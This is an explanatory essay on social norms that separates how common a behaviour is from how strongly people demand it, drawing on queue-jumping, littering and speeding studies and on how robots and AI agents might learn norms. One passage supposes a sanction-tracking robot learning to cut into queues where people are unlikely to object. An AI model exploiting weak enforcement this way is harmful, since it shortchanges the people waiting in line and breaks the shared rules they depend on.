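# Social norms in machines: regular behaviour and the demand to conform

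## The two parts of a social norm: what people do and what they demand

Social norms are a group's informal rules of behaviour, such as forming a queue or keeping quiet in a library. Some also appear in written law, but most have no author or official text, and people learn them by living among others who follow them. Sociologists, economists, psychologists and philosophers study norms largely to explain how groups keep order when no authority is watching. Roboticists and computer scientists have started studying them more recently, because their machines now share corridors, shops and roads with people and software agents increasingly deal with one another.

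A social norm has two parts. People in a community behave in a certain way, and they require each other to do so. A community can have one part without the other. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do something, or not to do it, in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and enough of them demand that the others follow it. The share of the community that follows the instruction is its *prevalence*, and how strongly members require one another to follow it is its *normative demand*. Theorists dispute whether a norm needs both parts, but the definition at least lets an observer look for each separately.

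Prevalence and demand are properties of an instruction in a particular context, and contexts are narrow. When Malle and colleagues asked people to state the rules for everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the rules applied to only one scene. The word "enough" is imprecise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) notes that a norm can exist without universal compliance, that groups usually tolerate more deviance from new or unimportant norms than from entrenched ones, and that individuals differ in how many followers they need to see before they conform. Demand also varies in strength, and English has many expressions for its degrees, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden".

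### Four combinations

| | People demand it | People do not demand it |
|---|---|---|
| **Most people do it** | Getting in line to order coffee | Putting milk in the coffee |
| **Many people do not do it** | Keeping to the speed limit | Humming while waiting for the coffee |

The two coffee examples in the top row come from Malle and colleagues. A visitor counting customers in a café might find that nearly all of them queue and most take milk. The visitor could not tell from the counts alone that queuing is a norm and taking milk is a popular preference. To find that out, the visitor would have to see how people react when somebody does otherwise. They comment when a customer walks straight to the counter but not when one drinks black coffee. Humming is neither common nor required, but it is not forbidden.

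With speed limits, what people do often differs from what they demand. *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) reports a survey of 2,699 American drivers. About 83% thought that people important to them would disapprove of driving 15 mph over the limit on a freeway, yet 48% said they had done it at least once in the previous 30 days. Drivers may underreport their own speeding, but measured speeds in Britain also show widespread violation. According to the government's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*, 43% of cars exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads in free-flowing traffic in 2024, as did 44% on motorways.

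The American survey covers other behaviour too, and it separates drivers who expect some disapproval from those who expect complete disapproval. The percentages from Zhang and Steinbach are these:

| Behaviour | Expect at least some disapproval | Expect complete disapproval | Did it in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph over the limit on a freeway | 83 | 41 | 48 |
| Holding and talking on a phone | 85 | 46 | 32 |
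| 10 mph over the limit on a residential street | 90 | 53 | 37 |
| Running a light that had just turned red | 95 | 62 | 28 |
| Reading a text or email | 94 | 64 | 38 |
| Driving while barely able to stay awake | 98 | 76 | 20 |
| Scrolling through social media | 98 | 80 | 10 |
| Driving after drinking, possibly over the limit | 97 | 86 | 7 |

Nearly all drivers expect some disapproval of everything on the list, so the first column of figures barely distinguishes one behaviour from another. The share who expect complete disapproval varies much more, and fewer drivers generally admit to the behaviours where that share is higher. The relationship is loose, however. Drivers read messages at the wheel more often than they run red lights, though they expect about the same disapproval for both. The drink-driving figure is low partly because some drivers do not drink, and fear of a crash or of the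 police also restrains people, so the table cannot prove that disapproval explains the differences. It is consistent with the view of Malle and colleagues that strong demand and high prevalence usually go together but neither reduces to the other. They add that demand sometimes persists after people have begun to drop the behaviour, and that many people can follow a rule with only modest demand behind it if doing so benefits them.

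What drivers demand of each other is less clear. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (2026) reports on focus groups with 58 drivers and a survey of more than 16,000. Many in the groups treated about 10 mph over the posted limit as acceptable, and drivers often saw somebody slower than the surrounding traffic as the problem. In the survey, 49% agreed that going with the flow of traffic was safer for them than obeying the limit. So the same road has at least two instructions, the posted limit and an unwritten one somewhat above it, each with its own prevalence and its own demand. It also matters which community is making the demand. Zhang and Steinbach asked about "people who are important to you", presumably mostly family and friends, who may want something different from what the motorist behind wants.

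The demand to conform can survive even when hardly anyone complies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social norms retells the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, who were starving when he studied them. They hunted alone so that they would not have to share the catch, and they went out of their way to avoid receiving gifts. Hiding their catch and avoiding gifts only makes sense if the Ik had a rule about sharing, though somebody who counted acts of sharing might have concluded that they had none.

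### Other names for the two parts

Psychologists make much the same distinction in different terms. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, separate the *descriptive norm*, what most people do, from the *injunctive norm*, what most people approve or disapprove of. They argue that people copy what others do because it is evidence of what is sensible and copying it can save effort, and that people are influenced by what others approve of because of social sanctions. Since people often do what they approve of, the two norms are easy to confuse, and a researcher can learn more from one case in which they conflict than from many in which they agree.

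The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes two kinds of belief a person can have about a rule. An *empirical expectation* is a belief that enough others will follow it. A *normative expectation* is a belief that enough others think one ought to follow it, and may sanction those who don't. On her account, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people prefer to conform to a social norm provided they hold both expectations. These expectations are a person's estimates of prevalence and demand in a community, and they can be badly wrong. In one 1972 study, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. A new landlord who learned the rules by asking them what others would do would have wrongly concluded that many were reluctant.

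A *convention* is a regularity that each person wants to follow as long as the others do, such as driving on one side of the road. Self-interest is enough to sustain it, because a driver on the wrong side is in immediate danger whether or not anyone disapproves. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is only a shared habit, because people would do it whatever their neighbours did. Queueing differs from both because it also needs people to object to queue-jumping. A customer who walks to the front gets coffee sooner, and gains the most when everybody else is standing in line.

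People who mind a violation can respond with a *sanction*, which is any response that leaves the violator worse off, from a frown or a refusal to talk to a fine. *Enforcement* is the practice of noticing violations and sanctioning them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) counts disapproving body language, open criticism, gossip, ostracism and even physical violence as enforcement. Some theorists make sanctions part of what a norm is. Malle and colleagues leave them out because a community might uphold a norm without ever having needed to punish anyone. That seems right, but it creates a problem for a *newcomer*, meaning an agent that enters a community without knowing its rules. When everybody complies, nobody objects, so the newcomer can't tell from watching whether a regular behaviour is demanded or merely common.

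### What a machine can have and lack

Suppose two delivery robots collect orders at a café where customers leave a gap in the queue so that people can get to the door. Both robots leave the gap, one because its maker gave it a fixed stopping point that happens to be clear of the door, and the other because it has learned that people object when something blocks the way. On an ordinary day they look the same. Then the owner rearranges the tables, the path to the door shifts, and a customer tells each robot that it is in the way. The first robot stays where it is, while the second backs up and leaves the gap in the new place the next morning. A third robot might also object when another machine blocks the door.

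By the standard of Malle and colleagues, the robot with the fixed stopping point does not comply with a norm. They hold that an agent represents a norm when it knows that people follow an instruction and demand that others follow it, and that the agent complies when it tries to follow the instruction for those reasons. If the reasons must be conscious, much human queueing would probably fail this strict standard too, since people join the end of a line without thinking. It is easier to test how people and machines respond to an objection than to test their reasons.

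Two kinds of artificial agent recur in this research. A *reinforcement-learning agent* is a program that learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and over many rounds adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Other agents' disapproval can lower the reward. A *language-model agent* is built around a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations. Surrounding software describes a situation to the model in words and carries out the actions the model writes in reply, such as sending a message or moving one step. The model's training text includes a great deal of human writing about norms, but not necessarily the rules of the particular group the agent joins.

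In 2019 Malle and colleagues doubted that learning from behaviour or from reward produces norms in a machine. An agent that learns in either way finds out which action is best in a context, but not whether a norm, a desire, a habit or anatomy makes it best. People walk upright, for example, because their bodies make it convenient, and nobody insists on it. Such an agent cannot state the rule it follows, and it cannot recognise that two rules conflict, because it has no rules to compare. Language models have since weakened part of this objection, because they readily put rules into words. But an agent can recite a rule about queues and still miss that the people around it are enforcing a different one.

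### Complying, receiving demands, making demands

An agent in a community with norms may take on three roles. It complies when it acts as the norm requires, for whatever reason. It receives demands when it notices an objection and changes its behaviour because of it. It makes demands when it objects to what others do. Human adults generally do all three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on normative cognition notes that people who adopt a norm often become motivated both to follow it and to enforce it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Normativity* describes the empirical field as the study of how agents represent, follow and enforce norms.

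A machine can have some parts of a social norm without the others. A tram keeps to its side of the road because the rails hold it there, and telling it to move has no effect. A voice assistant, by contrast, turns its volume down when someone tells it to. A speed camera is used to demand that every passing driver keep to the limit, though no one makes demands of the camera.

Work on artificial agents from 2026 covers each of the roles. *Reading the Room* (2026) proposes a separate module that secures compliance by editing a newcomer's draft output to fit a norm inferred from the community. In *NormGym* (2026), a newcomer enters a simulated grid world with a hidden norm and has to infer it while pursuing its own task. It learns from how the others behave and from the public sanctions that follow violations, including its own, so it must be able to receive a demand. *Norm Enforcement for AI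 Agents* (2026) lets agents report one another for violations, which may get the offender banned. The agents' written instructions also make reporting violations every agent's responsibility. These agents can therefore make demands, but whether they would object to a violation without being told to is a separate question.

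## Standing in line: what makes queueing a norm

People in an ordinary queue have no instructions to report violations, but some object to queue-jumpers anyway. In the spring of 1978, the psychologist Stanley Milgram sent graduate students to cut into queues around New York to find out how often people object and who does so. Milgram, Liberty, Toledo and Wackenhut published the results in *Response to Intrusion Into Waiting Lines* (1986). The experiment is useful for comparing theories of norms because nearly everyone agrees that queueing is a norm, while theorists disagree about what makes it one.

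### The intrusion experiment

The students visited 129 queues at railway ticket counters, betting shops and other places. PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?* describes the procedure. A *confederate*, someone secretly working for the experimenters, walked up between the third and fourth person in line, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here" in a neutral tone, stepped in and faced forward. The confederate left when somebody admonished them, or after one minute if nobody did. Another student recorded the reactions.

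Milgram and colleagues used either one or two intruders per queue. They also placed no, one or two confederates directly behind the point of intrusion, who had joined the queue in the ordinary way and did nothing when an intruder arrived. They tested each of the six combinations on between 20 and 24 queues.

Somebody objected in roughly half of the queues. Krawczyk, Gronek and colleagues (2014), in *If others jump to the queue front, how long I will wait?*, break the objections down by kind. In 10% of the queues somebody took physical action, from tapping the intruder on the shoulder to pushing them out of the line. In 21% people objected in words, and in 15% they used only hostile looks or gestures. With two intruders and no passive confederates, somebody objected in 91% of the queues.

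Krawczyk and colleagues also reproduce the results by position. The column headings give the number of intruders and of passive confederates, and the figures are the percentage of people in each position who objected:

| Position | 1 intruder, 0 passive | 1 intruder, 1 passive | 1 intruder, 2 passive | 2 intruders, 0 passive | 2 intruders, 1 passive | 2 intruders, 2 passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
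| Two places ahead | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Just ahead | 22.7 | 12.5 | 5 | 21.7 | 10 | 10 |
| 1st behind | 36.4 | confederate | confederate | 86.9 | confederate | confederate |
| 2nd behind | 14.3 | 16.7 | confederate | 43.5 | 20 | confederate |
| 3rd behind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.1 | 0 | 15 |
| 4th behind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.8 |

Everyone behind a single intruder loses one place in line. If that loss alone moved people to object, the third person behind should object as often as the first, but in these queues the third person behind a single intruder never did. Milgram and colleagues concluded that the loss of a place could not account for all their results and that how people are arranged in a line also matters. The person directly behind the intruder has the best view of what happened, and the others seem to think objecting is that person's job. The queue researcher France Leclerc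 told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that this person is under a lot of pressure because the others expect them to say something.

*Intrusions Into Waiting Lines* (Schmitt, Dubé and Leclerc, 1992) reports an experiment at Grand Central Station on the pressure against cutting in line. A confederate cut in directly ahead of a customer who was either last in line or had two other confederates behind them. Of the 30 customers at the end of the line, 11 reacted. Of the 30 with people behind them, 18 did, although their own loss was no greater. Some people apparently object on behalf of the rest of the line.

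People ahead of an intruder lose nothing, yet 5 of the 22 who stood just ahead of a single intruder in Milgram's experiment objected. Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008), in *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, asked fans of the rock group who were waiting overnight for good places near the stage about imaginary intrusions. According to *The Psychologist*, fans in a second survey, of 206 people in Atlanta, said they would be equally upset whether somebody pushed in behind them or in front. Such answers are weaker evidence than behaviour in a real queue. The researchers also thought that self-interest might play some part, since fans could lose their own places if order broke down anywhere in the line.

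The effect of the passive confederates is harder to interpret. With one intruder and two passive confederates, only one person objected across 20 queues, and that person stood ahead of the intruder. The confederates took the place of the person most likely to object, but their silence may also have led others to see the intrusion as acceptable. The evidence for this is mixed. The second person behind a single intruder objected about as often when a silent confederate stood in between as when an ordinary customer did. With two intruders, the second person objected much less often behind a silent confederate (20%) than behind an ordinary customer (43.5%), which suggests some influence. The third person behind two intruders objected slightly more often when two silent confederates stood in between, though the difference was only three people instead of two.

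### What the rule permits

"First come, first served" poorly describes the rule that people enforce. At Grand Central, Schmitt and colleagues also had the intruder pose as a friend of somebody in line. Only 7 of 60 customers reacted, compared with 29 of 60 when the intruder appeared to know nobody, even though the customers lost one place in both cases.

An excuse can also make a difference, even if it is a poor one. *Cutting in Line* (Allon and Hanany, 2012) notes that in many retail banks some customers try to cut the line, usually by saying that their business is urgent, while in other queues people aggressively refuse to allow it. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, summarised by Krawczyk and colleagues, 60% of people let somebody use a copying machine when the person simply asked. When the person said they had to make copies, a reason that applies to anyone using the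 machine, 93% agreed, almost as many as the 94% who agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush.

Customers also tolerate delays caused by the people serving them. Leclerc told the newspaper that people generally did not mind when a bank teller closed for a break, because they attributed it to a business rule. Someone who cuts in line may annoy them more, even if the delay is shorter.

Long queues develop further rules. In August 1967 the psychologist Leon Mann studied about 10,000 people waiting in 22 queues for tickets at the Melbourne Cricket Ground. Many took turns to wait, and one person could hold up to four places. Of the 95 interviewees nearest the front, 39% belonged to such a shift system, and 46% had seen a hostile response to somebody trying to push in. Only 25% considered place-keeping permissible. If respondents had the shifts in mind, more of them used the system than thought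 it permissible, but they may have been thinking of something looser, such as holding a place for an absent stranger.

A robot that tracked the order of arrival and objected whenever anyone departed from it would enforce a rule that the people in line do not have. It would object when someone joined a friend in line, and when a customer went ahead after the others had just agreed to it.

### Rival accounts of a norm

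In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions as solutions to coordination problems. Nearly everyone follows a convention because they expect nearly everyone else to follow it and want to do what the others do. Some features of a queue fit this account. Nobody much minds whether the line runs along the wall or the counter, as long as everybody joins the same one.

Waiting one's turn does not fit Lewis's account of convention. Suppose ten people are waiting and each takes two minutes to serve. A newcomer who joins at the back waits 20 minutes, and one who slips in behind the third person waits six. The intruder saves 14 minutes, and the seven people behind each wait two minutes longer, a total of 14 minutes. The newcomer gains only because the others stay in line. Lewis's conventions do not depend on disapproval to make selfish people conform, though he thought people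 tend to disapprove of someone who breaks a convention, since the breach goes against what they want and reasonably expect.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), gave disapproval a larger role. A habit and a social rule both require most of the group to behave alike, but with a rule, people also treat deviation as a fault, criticise it, and regard the criticism as justified. Hart imagined an observer who watches a traffic signal and learns only that cars will probably stop when it turns red, just as clouds mean rain. The observer might predict the traffic very well and still miss that drivers take the red light as a reason to stop. One reply in Milgram's experiment was "No way! The line's back there." The speaker mentioned the rule, not their own lost time, and evidently expected the intruder to accept it. Hart's account fits the queue well, but it doesn't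 settle how much criticism a rule requires, and people in half of the queues stayed silent.

Cristina Bicchieri would say that customers wait because they expect others to wait and to think waiting is right. Kelly and Davis (2017) point out in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology* that her definition does not strictly require sanctions, though people who hold such expectations often expect sanctions as well. Bicchieri calls the people whose conduct and opinions count for a given rule a *reference network*. In a queue, these are mostly strangers who will disperse within minutes. *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2018) treats this as a puzzle, because theories of informal order usually rely on close-knit groups whose members can punish one another, yet queues are stable without such ties or help from the law.

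In *Explaining Norms* (2013), Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood drop the requirement of regular behaviour. In their view, a group has a norm if a significant share of its members hold certain attitudes, such as believing that one must wait one's turn or disapproving of people who don't, and a significant share know that the others hold them. The norm of queueing would survive a day on which everybody pushed in, if they all still believed they should have waited and knew that the others believed it too.

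By contrast, Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, describe social norms as patterns of conformity that social pressure or sanctions maintain to some degree, whatever attitudes lie behind them. Most theorists, they argue, start from a special human capacity for thinking about what one ought to do, but disagree about whether it consists of rules, emotions, beliefs or shared goals. This disagreement has stalled research on animals. Chimpanzees sometimes intervene to prevent infanticide, for example, and whether this could count as a norm depends on which capacity a researcher requires. Westra and Andrews would expect people in a queue to wait for different reasons, such as habit, fairness or dread of a scene. On their account, a robot could take part in a norm without having any thoughts about what it ought to do.

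*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) instead places the regularity in how people react to behaviour. It calls a behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. Sanctions include anything said or done that conveys approval or disapproval. A pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of precedent, whether or not they have the preferences in Lewis's definition. The pattern must also hold generally among strangers, unlike an arrangement between two friends who take turns paying for dinner. The positional results from New York fit this account quite well, since the objections seem to follow a custom in which the nearest person speaks first.

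Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) develop a more ambitious version of the theory in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. They oppose it to rational-choice theories, which explain behaviour by supposing that people choose whatever they value most. They propose that people instead complete patterns, much as a language model continues a text, by working out what someone like them does in a situation like this. They accept that incentives affect behaviour, but object that rational-choice models need somebody to supply numbers for what people want, and that small changes in those numbers can reverse the result.

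They also consider their own theory simpler. It may be, but the idea that people complete whatever pattern they have learned could have explained any result Milgram got. His experiment could at least refute the crudest rational-choice explanation, that people object in proportion to what they lose. A better version would add that each person would rather let someone else risk speaking up.

Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast offer a more interesting rational-choice theory in *What Is Law?* (2012). They model a community without police, whose members deter wrongdoing by punishing it together. This works only if the members share a way of classifying acts as wrong or not. *Reading the Room*, which Hadfield co-wrote, accordingly treats norms as *equilibria* of groups that sanction violations, meaning states in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. On this view, a customer speaks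 up more readily when confident that the others will also see a violation. That would explain why so few people at Grand Central challenged an apparent friend. It may also partly explain why two intruders provoked so many more objections than one, although two intruders also delayed everybody behind them twice as long.

The accounts differ most on whether people must comply and whether they must sanction:

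| Account | Must most people comply? | Must people sanction violations? |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis, on conventions | Yes | No |
| Hart | Yes | They must criticise them |
| Bicchieri | Only for the norm to be in force | No |
| Brennan and colleagues | No | No |
| Westra and Andrews | There must be a pattern of conformity | Pressure or sanctions, to some degree |
| Leibo and colleagues | Unclear | Yes, but a frown is enough |
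| Hadfield and Weingast | In equilibrium, yes | Yes, or be ready to |

### Do norms need sanctions?

Malle and colleagues, who leave sanctions out of their definition, could point to rules that nobody breaks. In most cafés no customer has ever walked behind the counter to make their own coffee, so nobody has had to stop one, yet there is plainly a rule against it. Hadfield and Weingast have a good reply, which is that nobody has to carry out a threat that works perfectly. Customers may stay on their side of the counter because the staff are ready to react, and a record of past reactions would not show that readiness.

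Silence after an actual violation is a better example for Malle and colleagues. In about half of Milgram's queues, nobody did anything when somebody broke the rule in plain view. PsyBlog lists the explanations Milgram considered. People who challenge an intruder may lose their own place, and a fight would delay everybody. People in a queue also stand one behind another, facing the same way, which makes it hard to act as a group. They may still have minded. Kelly and Davis hold that other motives can override a person's impulse to punish violations. The intruders felt the rule too. Some of the students were nauseous before they stepped into line, before anybody had objected.

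The sanctions in these queues also look too weak to hold the line together by themselves. Let *G* be the time that an intruder saves, *c* the unpleasantness of a challenge, measured in minutes of waiting, and *p* the chance that somebody objects. Assume that any objection sends the intruder away with nothing gained. Cutting in then pays on average when

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pc*.

If *p* is one half, cutting in is worthwhile whenever *c* is less than *G*. In the ten-person queue, a telling-off would have to be worse than 14 minutes of waiting to deter a selfish newcomer. For a pair of intruders, with *p* at 0.91, it would have to be worse than only about a minute and a half of waiting. The assumption exaggerates the deterrent, because a determined intruder can ignore a dirty look.

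Leibo and colleagues would rightly object that nobody knows how many minutes people would wait to avoid a telling-off. Many people probably would wait 14 minutes, but largely because they already accept the rule and would feel ashamed of breaking it. Somebody who did not care about queueing would hardly be bothered by a stranger's remark. So the sanction gets much of its force from an attitude that it is supposed to explain.

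The best argument for including sanctions in the definition is that without them it is hard to tell a norm from a widely shared irritation. When a customer starts reading the menu only after reaching the till, the people behind dislike it, know that the others do too, and might well agree, if asked, that customers should decide beforehand. This comes close to being a norm on Brennan and colleagues' account, but on Hadfield and Weingast's it isn't one until people are prepared to do something about it. Kelly and Davis lean towards Hadfield and Weingast's view, arguing that if reward and punishment don't help explain why a behaviour is common, perhaps nobody cares whether people do it.

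How often people enforce the rule depends on what counts as a sanction. If a sigh counts, as it does for Leibo and colleagues, then the people behind the menu reader probably are sanctioning, and few cases remain in which people disapprove without showing it. If only physical action counts, people enforced the rule in a tenth of Milgram's queues. It seems best to treat sanctions as evidence of demand, since people can require something of each other without saying so, although it is hardly a demand if nobody would ever express it in any way.

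The choice affects what a machine would learn from experience. A robot that tracked sanctions would estimate how likely each action is to provoke a reaction, and how severe that reaction would be. In Milgram's queues it would find that a single intruder can cut in ahead of two passive people at almost no risk, and it would learn to look for queues where people are unlikely to object. A robot that tracked demand would estimate how many people mind, and it would treat an objection as strong evidence that they do and silence as only weak evidence that they don't. Suppose it starts out thinking that people are as likely to forbid cutting in as not to care, and that if they forbid it, somebody will object half the time. After one unopposed intrusion, it should still put the chance that they forbid it at one in three.

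The second robot has the harder task, partly because silence can be a sanction. *Reading the Room* points out that groups often punish people by avoiding them, excluding them or no longer cooperating with them, without indicating which rule they broke. Online communities frequently remove or ignore posts without explanation. Silence in a discussion forum may therefore be the punishment, while in a ticket queue it may mean that people have let the matter go.

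### Can a norm exist if few people obey it?

The Ik, who hid their food to avoid sharing it, remain the best example of a norm that people widely break. Brennan and colleagues can readily call the sharing rule a norm, and so can Bicchieri. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she distinguishes between a norm existing and being in force. A norm exists if enough people know the rule and would prefer to follow it if they expected others to follow it and to expect the same of them. It is in force when enough people actually hold those expectations and comply. A group can therefore have a norm that almost everyone breaks because they expect others to break it.

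People at a bus stop might know roughly who arrived first but still crowd around the door when the bus pulls in. Most of them might say, if asked, that people ought to board in order. Nobody reproaches anyone for pushing, because they are all pushing, and the person who hangs back gets the last seat. It would be odd to tell a visitor that the custom is to queue. Hart would deny that these passengers have a rule, and so would Westra and Andrews, since there is no pattern of conformity for pressure to maintain. The definition by Malle and colleagues leads to the same conclusion, because too few people follow the instruction.

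Leibo and colleagues describe norms in two ways that differ on whether the behaviour must actually occur. Their glossary calls a behaviour normative if a pattern of sanctioning encourages it, which allows for a rule that people enforce but mostly break. Elsewhere in the same work, they describe norms as patterns of behaviour that such sanctioning induces, which requires the behaviour to occur.

Bicchieri's distinction fits the bus stop better than a plain yes or no. If the driver calls out "one at a time, please", the passengers may well form a line within seconds, in order of arrival. People with no shared idea of queueing would need a longer explanation. The rule was out of force, and the driver's call restored it by giving each passenger a reason to expect the others to comply.

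A delivery robot trying to board would need to know both how people are behaving now and what they would demand if the others queued. If it tracked only demand, it would wait its turn while others pushed, and miss the bus. It would push with the rest if it tracked only prevalence, and would keep pushing after the driver had spoken, until it had seen enough orderly boarding to update its estimate. To switch in time, it would need to have learned that these passengers' willingness to queue depends on what they expect of one another, and to recognise that the driver's remark changes those expectations.

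## Littering: how common behaviour and disapproval each affect conduct

The passengers at the bus stop push because the others push, although most of them think people should board in order. To find out how much people care about what others do and how much about what others approve of, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the other steady. Littering is convenient for this because nearly everyone disapproves of it, and a researcher can make it look common in one place and rare in another by scattering rubbish.

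### Leaflets on windscreens

Cialdini and colleagues carried out the first of their five littering experiments in a hospital's multi-storey car park. They tucked a large leaflet about road safety under the windscreen wiper of every car, where it partly blocked the driver's view. There were no bins, so drivers had to take the leaflet with them or drop it. The researchers had either cleaned the floor beforehand or covered it with leaflets, sweet wrappers, cigarette ends and paper cups. As drivers came out of the lift, a confederate walked towards them and dropped a leaflet in plain view or walked past without dropping anything.

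The fourth experiment came out of an accident. On a windy day the scattered rubbish blew against a wall and lay there in a neat line, as if somebody had swept it, and hardly any drivers littered. The researchers suspected that drivers had taken the line as a sign of disapproval. They tested this by comparing scattered litter with litter that they had swept into three large piles. These are the percentages of drivers in the two experiments who dropped their own leaflet:

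| State of the floor | Confederate walked past | Confederate dropped a leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14 | 6 |
| Littered, first experiment | 32 | 54 |
| Littered, fourth experiment | 33 | 45 |
| Litter swept into piles | 29 | 18 |

Drivers littered more where others seemed to have littered. This result is the least surprising and has held up best. *Are Academics Messy?* (2009) reports that 59% of staff and postgraduates littered in a university common room when it was messy, and 18% when it was tidy.

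Drivers who saw a confederate drop a leaflet littered more than other drivers if the floor was already littered, but less if it was clean. If they were copying the confederate, they should have littered more in both places. If they were thinking about the damage, they should also have littered more on the clean floor, because a second leaflet spoils it less than the first. Cialdini and colleagues propose that the falling leaflet makes people look at the floor, where they see either that many others have littered or that almost nobody except the confederate has.

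The evidence from the clean floor is thin, however, because the percentages come from 7 of 50 drivers and 2 of 31, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers therefore looked for the same effect without a visible litterer. At an amusement park they gave leaflets to 358 visitors, who then turned a corner onto a path with between 0 and 16 of the same leaflets on the ground. On the clean path 18% littered. With one leaflet on the ground 10% did, and with the largest numbers about 40% did. The drop with one leaflet could also have been chance. In a women's dormitory they used something harder to overlook, a hollowed-out piece of watermelon rind, and watched what 484 residents did with fliers from their mailboxes. On a clean floor 10.7% littered. With only the rind there 3.6% did, a statistically significant drop, and with the rind among a lot of other litter 26.7% did.

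The deterrent effect of a single piece of litter may still not be real. Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues (2021) ran two field experiments and one online, with 1,798 participants in all, and published their plans in advance. They confirmed that people litter less in clean places, but people littered as much around a single piece of litter as in a fully littered place. This is harder to understand given their online experiment, in which a single piece of litter brought the rule against littering to mind more than a clean place did and strengthened the impression that others don't litter, much as the original theory predicts. Cialdini and Jacobson (2021), in *The role of perceptual and decisional narrowing*, object that the behaviour in the replication fits poorly with this finding and with much other research on norms. They think the conflicting results can be reconciled, and that a narrowing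 of perception and decision-making plays a part. Until researchers can predict when a single piece of litter will deter people and when it will encourage them, it seems safest to rely only on the comparison of clean and littered places.

The original researchers advised starting with a clean place and cleaning it often, because they thought littering begins to increase once there is a second piece of rubbish. They never recommended leaving out one piece as a deterrent.

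### Signs of disapproval

Sweeping the litter into piles signals disapproval while leaving the apparent number of litterers about the same. When the confederate dropped a leaflet, 18% of drivers littered near the piles and 45% among scattered litter. When the confederate just walked past, the piles made almost no difference, so drivers apparently had to notice the sign of disapproval before it affected them. Another possible explanation is that drivers wanted to be unlike the confederate, who looked worse dropping a leaflet next to somebody's neat piles than adding to a general mess.

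The fifth experiment did not use a litterer. The researchers put leaflets with five different messages on cars outside a public library. Of the drivers whose leaflet asked them not to litter, 10% dropped it. The figure was 15% for a leaflet about recycling, 18% for one about turning off lights, 22% for one about voting and 25% for one about visiting an art museum. Students had rated recycling, turning off lights and voting as about equally strong norms, with recycling the most closely related to littering and voting the least. The researchers concluded that a reminder of one rule also brings similar rules to mind. The gradual rise supports this, though the only statistically significant difference between individual messages was between the littering and art museum leaflets. The "Please Do Not Litter" leaflet was also a request, so some drivers may have complied out of politeness.

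Cialdini and colleagues concluded that how common a behaviour is and how much others disapprove of it can each change what people do, depending on which one they have in mind. They admitted that they could not measure which one their subjects were thinking about. A single piece of rubbish in a clean place might remind people that others object to litter, not that others rarely drop it. Without such a measurement, the theory is hard to refute, because a researcher can explain most results afterwards by supposing that people were thinking of one and not the other.

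Some newer field experiments combine messages about what people do and what they ought to do. Mundt, Batzke and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness and context dependency of social norm interventions*, used a stick figure called Toni to convey both. Women in a German university restroom used fewer paper towels when Toni was on display, and so did women at a Christmas market, though the effect there was smaller. Because Toni conveyed both messages, the experiments cannot separate their effects.

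### Objections in the Athens metro

Nobody in the car park told anyone off. To see how often people do, Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (*Norm enforcement in the city*, 2012) staged 300 violations in the main metro station in Athens. They broke two rules that passengers there follow: stand on the right of the escalator so that others can walk up on the left, and don't litter.

To test the escalator rule, a member of the research team walked up the left side, stopped, and blocked the way for about eight seconds. The team member ignored the first request to move, and the researchers counted an objection only if the person behind insisted. To test the littering rule, a team member waited until one passenger was three or four metres behind, then threw a ball of paper or a plastic bottle on the floor. In this test, the researchers counted any reprimand as an objection.

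Passengers objected to 29 of the 150 escalator violations (19.3%) and to 6 of the 150 acts of littering (4%). Another eight asked the escalator blocker to move but gave up when the blocker ignored them. If those eight are counted as objecting, as they would have been for littering, about a quarter of passengers objected on the escalator.

The team also described one of the two violations to each of 150 other passengers. Of the 75 asked about littering, 68 said it would bother them "quite a lot" or "a lot", compared with 34 of the 75 asked about blocking the escalator. So passengers cared more about littering but objected to it about a fifth as often as they objected to blocking the escalator.

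Balafoutas and Nikiforakis think that passengers object less to littering than to standing on the left of an escalator partly because the rule against littering is so well known. In their survey, 89% believed that most or all passengers knew the littering rule, but only 33% believed this of the escalator rule. Somebody who stands on the left may be a visitor who doesn't know the rule, whereas a litterer breaks the rule knowingly and might well react aggressively if confronted. Of the respondents who minded littering but would not confront the litterer, 72% gave fear of retaliation as a reason, compared with 45% of those who minded the escalator violation but would not confront the violator. Respondents who thought the rule was widely known were also less willing to enforce it, though the correlation was weak.

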